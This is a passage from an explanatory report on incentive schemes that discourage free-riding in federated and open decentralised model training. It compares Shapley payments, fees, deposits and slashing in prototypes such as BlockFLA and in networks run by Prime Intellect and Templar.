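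The banks reach these prices by repeatedly adjusting their messages. This took tens of minutes on a test system built on the public blockchain Ethereum, while the training itself can take one to ten days. Tang and colleagues prove that the result is best for the group as a whole and that no member gains by using less computing power than it agreed to.

Payment depends on the number of completed rounds, which everyone can see, so the federation does not need to measure each member's share. A pretender could exploit this by immediately returning a made-up update, because the scheme checks speed but not quality. The scheme also guarantees each organisation only a payoff of at least zero, and a bank with plenty of data might earn more by training alone.

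Alkarmi and colleagues compare two ways of setting such payments when workers contribute data. One is the scheme of refunds and taxes that always reaches the joint optimum. The other, which Murhekar and others proposed in 2025, pays each worker its Shapley value. This is the average increase in the total value of everyone's models when that worker joins, taken over every possible order in which the workers could join one at a time.

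Shapley payments encourage too much work, though they seem fair. They average what a worker's data adds over every order in which the workers could join. In many of those orders the worker joins early, when there is little data and each sample is valuable, so the payment overstates what the sample is worth in the full federation. In one version of Alkarmi and colleagues' formula, with three identical workers and a cost of 0.01 per sample, each worker would use about 13 samples alone and 17 with Shapley payments, while the joint optimum is 9 each. A worker's net payoff is 0.60 alone, 0.69 with Shapley payments and 0.72 at the joint optimum.

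When workers' data differ, Shapley payments can leave some worse off than training alone. In a test with three workers, each holding 400 handwritten digits, and a moderate cost per sample, some workers had reason to leave. The refunds and taxes avoid this problem as long as nobody's data harms the others, but they reward workers less evenly. In one example with differing data, workers received between 80 and 139 per cent of their Shapley values.

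### What does it mean to eliminate free-riding?

Researchers mean different things when they say a remedy eliminates free-riding. Bornstein and colleagues say FACT does this because each worker contributes as much as it would alone. Tang and colleagues define free-riding as any departure from the contribution that is best for the group, so a worker that did too much would also count as a free-rider. Huang and colleagues look mainly at how many workers contribute.

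These definitions can conflict. At the joint optimum of the ten-worker example, each worker supplies 32 samples but would use 100 if working alone. By the usual definition, all ten are under-contributors, yet each is better off than under a rule that brings every contribution back up to 100.

The usual reply is that the extra data benefits people outside the federation. Once the example includes these outsiders' interests, a larger total is right only if they have a larger stake in the errors.

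| Rule | Samples per worker | Total samples | Loss per worker, before charges | Outsiders' stake that makes this total best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of 32, or shared fees of 31.6 | 32 | 316 | 63 | None |
| FACT | 100 | 1,000 | 110 | 9 times that of all ten workers together |
| Accuracy shaping | 195 | 1,949 | 200 | 37 times that of all ten workers together |

A total of 1,000 samples is better than 316 if outsiders have a little over twice the workers' combined stake. Outsiders could plausibly have that much at stake in a model that diagnoses cancer or steers a car, since its mistakes fall mainly on patients and road users, but this is less plausible for a model that recommends hotels to a company's own customers. Where outsiders have a large stake, it may be fairer for a government or charity to pay for the extra data than to take all the benefit of cooperation from the workers.

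### How the remedies compare

Rationing the model works best when members are alike. Payments let different kinds of members contribute in different ways. A small clinic that cannot label enough data can make up the shortfall with money, and a large hospital can receive enough money to make joining worthwhile.

| Remedy | Money needed | Trust in a server | What the federation must measure | Who is left out or pushed out |
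|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee that the federation keeps | Every worker pays | To keep the model from non-payers | Nothing | The largest contributors leave first |
| Fees shared among contributors | Every worker pays, and contributors get money back | To hold the money and count contributions | How much each worker did | Workers that cannot pay in advance |
| Deposit | Every worker locks up cash | To hold the deposits and judge breaches | Whether each worker's effort was real | Workers short of cash, wary of risk or with unusual data, and often those with the most data |
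| Accuracy shaping | None | To know costs, guard the full model and hand out worse ones fairly | How much each worker did | Nobody, but small contributors get a worse model |
| Minimum contribution | None | To set the minimum and refuse the model | Whether each worker met the minimum | Workers with little data or high costs |
| FACT | Every worker pays, and contest winners get money back | To set the charges and run the contest | How much each worker did | Workers that cannot pay in advance |
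| Sponsor's reward | The sponsor pays | To pay what it promised | How much each worker did | Nobody directly, but it needs a sponsor |
| Payments between organisations, as designed by Tang and colleagues | Members that gain most pay the others | None, if a smart contract runs the negotiation | The number of rounds completed | Members that would do better alone |

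## Where have deposits been tried, and with what results?

Researchers have tried deposits mostly in prototypes, where simulated workers had no real money to lose. Open training networks, which pay strangers to help build language models, have gone beyond prototypes. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect penalised participants 37 times while collecting four million pieces of work, and it counted all 37 as false alarms. None of these trials shows whether deposits make federation members who hold private data contribute more.

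### What researchers had built by 2022

In *Decentral and Incentivized Federated Learning Frameworks* (2022), Witt, Heyer and colleagues searched twelve databases for systems that combine federated learning, a blockchain and rewards for workers. They found 422 publications, examined 40 in depth, and checked their findings with the systems' designers. They judged none of the 40 ready for production. One of the 40 was their own 2021 protocol, which pays workers out of their deposits.

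Of the 40 papers in the review, 33 reported experiments, and only 15 of those built the blockchain part. The other 18 simulated it or estimated its effects. The review lists thirteen designs for public platforms such as Ethereum, but none of them ran on the platform's real public network because the fees would have been enormous. Nearly all the experiments used standard image datasets, such as handwritten digits.

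Nine of the 40 systems measured contributions at least partly by how much data a worker used, a figure that is reliable only if the worker is honest.

### Three ways to arrange a deposit

Three prototypes use deposits in different ways. *BlockFLA* (Desai, Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu, 2020) puts both the accuser's and the accused's money at risk. In *Blockchain-Based Federated Learning* (Jaberzadeh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2023), workers evaluate one another. Several of the same researchers then proposed a partial penalty for low scores in *Enhancing Scalability and Reliability in Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning With Blockchain* (Shrestha, Jaberzadeh and colleagues, 2023).

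| Scheme | Who pays a deposit | Who judges a breach | Where forfeited money goes | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | Every worker | A smart contract, after another worker makes an accusation | The remaining workers | Speed, transaction fees and detection of sabotage |
| Jaberzadeh and colleagues | Every worker | Other workers, who score each model | Workers that contributed accurate data | Accuracy, running time and the cost of encryption |
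| Shrestha and colleagues | Every worker, the same fixed sum | A smart contract, which compares scores with a threshold | Whoever commissioned the training | Accuracy and running time |

None of the three tested whether the deposit changed what workers did.

### BlockFLA and the risk of accusing

BlockFLA is designed to deter sabotage rather than free-riding. The sabotage in question is planting a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes a model misread any input carrying a particular mark. Workers send their updates to a private blockchain, which averages them, and post a hash of each update on a public one. A worker that suspects another can raise an alarm. The system then compares the stored update with the public hash, so the accused cannot substitute a harmless version, and the accuser can run a detection program on the update.

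An accuser loses its own deposit if the accusation fails, which discourages well-founded claims as well as frivolous ones. Suppose ten workers have each deposited $100. A successful accusation splits the culprit's $100 among the other nine, so the accuser gains $11, as do the eight who kept quiet. A failed accusation costs the accuser $100. On money alone, it should accuse only if it is at least 90 per cent sure, or 99 per cent sure in a federation of 100 workers. Accusing is therefore a public good too, and workers have a reason to leave it to someone else.

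The detector's results are rarely that certain. It replays the training, finds the weights that matter most to the backdoor, and looks for the workers who changed those weights most. It works only if the attacker's mark and the labels that mark affects are known. With ten workers, it ranked the single attacker first. With 100 workers who held similar data, the ten attackers filled the top ten places. When the workers' data differed, only four of the top ten were attackers, so confiscating the top ten deposits would have punished six honest workers and missed six attackers.

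This check is unlikely to catch a worker that returns the model unchanged, because that worker has not altered any of the suspect weights. BlockFLA also pays more to workers that send their updates sooner, and a worker that skips training can be the fastest. To deter free-riding, a federation would need to use a different detector, which the design allows, and drop the speed bonus.

Desai and colleagues ran the public part of their system on Ropsten, an Ethereum test network whose currency was free. Posting a hash took 35 to 75 seconds and used about 0.0005 ether in fees. They also tried averaging the updates on their own copy of Ethereum, where uploading 300 million weights took more than 1,300 seconds, compared with 64 on the private blockchain they chose. They conclude that the penalty is an efficient deterrent, but they programmed the simulated attackers to attack regardless of it.

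### Scores from other workers

In the scheme of Jaberzadeh and colleagues, workers download one another's models after each round and score them on their own data. A smart contract combines the scores and rewards the best performers. A worker that supplies bad data is supposed to lose its deposit to the others. However, of the contract functions the researchers list, only the one that sets up the task requires a deposit, and the person commissioning the training calls it. The function for joining only registers the worker.

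In the tests, three or five honest workers trained models to recognise handwritten digits, reaching more than 95 per cent accuracy. One computer simulated all the workers and a local version of Ethereum, and every worker scored the models on the same 10,000 test images. Hospitals scoring one another's models on their own patients' data would disagree much more. They would also compete for the same reward, so each would have a reason to mark its rivals down.

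Shrestha and colleagues deduct a percentage of the deposit from any worker whose score falls below a threshold, refund the rest, and split the reward equally among the top workers. Each worker therefore risks only that percentage. In the earlier worked example, a federation that catches 60 per cent of pretenders must threaten each one with a $45 loss. If the penalty is a fifth of the deposit, each worker must deposit $225. A fixed threshold can also penalize a small hospital whose model scores badly because the hospital has few scans.

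Shrestha and colleagues compared training by three workers with and without a blockchain, then ran experiments with 8, 16 and 20 workers. Accuracy was similar in all the experiments, and training without the blockchain was faster. They expect the penalty to reduce free-riding but leave testing this to future work.

*Stake-Driven Rewards and Log-Based Free Rider Detection in Federated Learning* (2024) combines stake-based rewards with free-rider detection based on the log of workers' submissions. The workers detect free-riding, and the server that merges their updates identifies who is responsible. The researchers considered several ways a free-rider might disguise itself and tested the method with different proportions of free-riders. The experiments tested detection, but not whether the stake persuaded anyone to work.

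### What has changed since the review

There is little sign of change for federations with private data. In 2026 Witt and colleagues again wrote that no blockchain system for federated learning was ready for production, but they cited earlier research rather than a new survey. Liang and colleagues point out that secure public blockchains still perform much worse than a central server.

In *ZK-HybridFL* (2026), a worker that challenges an update puts tokens in escrow, much as an accuser does in BlockFLA. Outside services then check cryptographic proofs and decide whether the challenger gets its tokens back. These proofs could make accusing less risky. *AuditFL* (2026) proposes a contract-backed system for settling accounts in federations that anyone can join.

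The bigger change has come from outside federated learning, in networks where anyone with suitable hardware can help to build a language model.

### Prime Intellect: 37 penalties in four million samples

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect improved a language model with 32 billion weights using strangers' computers. The strangers only ran the current model on mathematics and programming problems and sent in its answers, which a trusted central cluster used to update the weights.

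A worker paid for running a large model has several ways to save on computing, and the designers built a check for each.

| How a worker could cheat | How the network checks |
|---|---|
| Run a different or simplified model | The worker submits a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, and a trusted validator recomputes it |
| Write answers with a small model, then use the large one only for the fingerprint | The validator looks at how likely the large model finds each word, because a small model's choices leave a different pattern |
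| Cut answers short | An answer must reach the maximum length or stop where the model gave stopping a probability above 10 per cent |
| Pick easy problems or reuse old ones | A formula based on the worker's address and the training step chooses the problems, and the validator repeats it |

Checking the fingerprint can be up to 100 times faster than producing the answer, and validators can save more time by checking only a random sample. If a file fails the check, the network expels the worker that sent it and takes some or all of its deposit. Before starting, honest workers confirm that they have downloaded the right version of the model, because an answer from a corrupted copy could bring a penalty.

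This took place on a test network, and the report gives no count of penalties. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), which does give one, describes a three-day run in which 1,253 graphics processors (GPUs) from around the world produced four million worked answers. Some models were too big for one machine, so each worker in a group ran one stage. If the final result passed, the network accepted the whole group's work. If it failed, a validator replayed the stages in order and slashed the deposit of the first worker that had gone wrong.

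The network slashed workers 37 times, which Prime Intellect presents as a false-alarm rate of 0.000925 per cent (37 divided by four million). The risk to each worker is higher than that rate, because a worker submits thousands of samples and one failure is enough to lose a stake. There was one penalty for every 34 GPUs. If each penalty hit a different GPU, about 3 per cent of GPUs had a false alarm, not far below the 5 per cent in the worked example.

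The figures also provide little evidence about deterrence. If all 37 penalties were mistakes, no real cheat lost a stake in the run. The threat of a penalty may have kept everyone honest, but the figures would be the same if few people had wanted to cheat in the first place.

### Templar: stakes for the judges

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a live run by Templar on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays for machine-learning work in its own currency. The run trained a model with 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could join without approval, and participants earned tokens with real value. The paper describes a stake only for validators, the computers that score the workers. Validators face penalties for dishonest or faulty scoring.

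In each round, workers train on public text and post their updates. A validator picks five workers, applies a scaled-down version of each one's update to the model, and measures how much the model's errors fall. These measurements vary widely from round to round, so the validator uses them only to rank the five workers and adjust each one's long-run rating, which is similar to a chess rating. The 15 workers with the highest scores supply the next change to the model.

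A free-rider could copy another worker's update, or send the same update under several names. To prevent this, the system assigns each worker its own text every round. An update normally improves the model more on the text the worker trained on than on other text. The validator records +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and multiplies the worker's rating by a running average of these scores. A worker that passes 80 per cent of the comparisons would have a multiplier of about 0.6. A copier has an even chance of passing each one, so its multiplier stays near zero.

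The payment formula also discourages honest participants from splitting their computing power among several workers. It subtracts the lowest score in the network from each worker's score, then squares the result. If the lowest score is zero and scores rise in proportion to computing power, someone with ten GPUs would earn 100 units by running them as one worker with a score of 10, but only 10 units by running them as ten workers with a score of 1 each.

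A worker that only pretends to contribute therefore loses future income rather than a deposit. For a worker that expects to take part for thousands of rounds, this income works much like a stake. Starting again under a new name does not help much, because every new worker begins with a multiplier of zero.

The finished model did about as well as one trained centrally. On three standard tests it scored 51.0, 71.4 and 59.2, against 51.0, 71.9 and 58.9 for the central model. In the first half of the run it improved faster per round than the central model. Lidin and colleagues suggest that the payments led workers to process more text than the standard script required, although they could not measure this directly. They do not report how many workers tried to copy or what the copiers earned.

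*Covenant-72B* (2026) used the same incentive system to train a model with 72 billion weights over the internet, again with open participation. Its validators compared each update's effect on assigned and unassigned text. They also rescaled the updates so that a faulty or hostile worker could not dominate the average.

### Psyche and Gensyn

Two other networks provide less evidence about deposits. Psyche, run by Nous Research, trained its first model, with 40 billion weights, on a test network, according to the company's *The Next Phase of Psyche*. Some computers act as witnesses and use Bloom filters to verify the results they receive, according to LambdaClass' *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*. A Bloom filter is a compact record of which items a computer has seen, so it can help confirm that a result arrived but cannot show that honest training produced it.

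Gensyn planned a test network in several phases, and only the last, the launch of its main network, would involve real economic value. A test network can show that the staking software works, but people may behave differently when their stakes are worth something.

### Why open networks rely on payment

A hospital joins a federation partly to get a better model, but workers in Prime Intellect's open network gained no special access by taking part, because Prime Intellect released the finished model, code and data to everyone. That rules out charging for access, so the only money a worker can gain or lose is the reward and any deposit.

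This changes the size of the deposit in the worked example. The costs and the false-alarm rate stay the same, but a worker now gains no extra value from the model by joining, so the reward has to cover the whole cost of the work.

| Reward | Deposits that work if the check catches 60% of pretenders | Deposits that work if it catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | None, because honest workers stay away | None |
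| $40 | $15 to $133 | None |
| $50 | $5 to $291 | $150 to $291 |
| $55 | $0 to $370 | $145 to $370 |

A $10 reward was enough in the federation because each member also gained $40 from the model. In an open network, the reward has to be at least $32 for any honest worker to join.

Open networks can also check work more easily because the validator can see the data. It can rerun a problem it assigned, or test an update on the text the worker should have used. A federation with private data could copy an open network's staking rules, but its detector would probably make far more mistakes.
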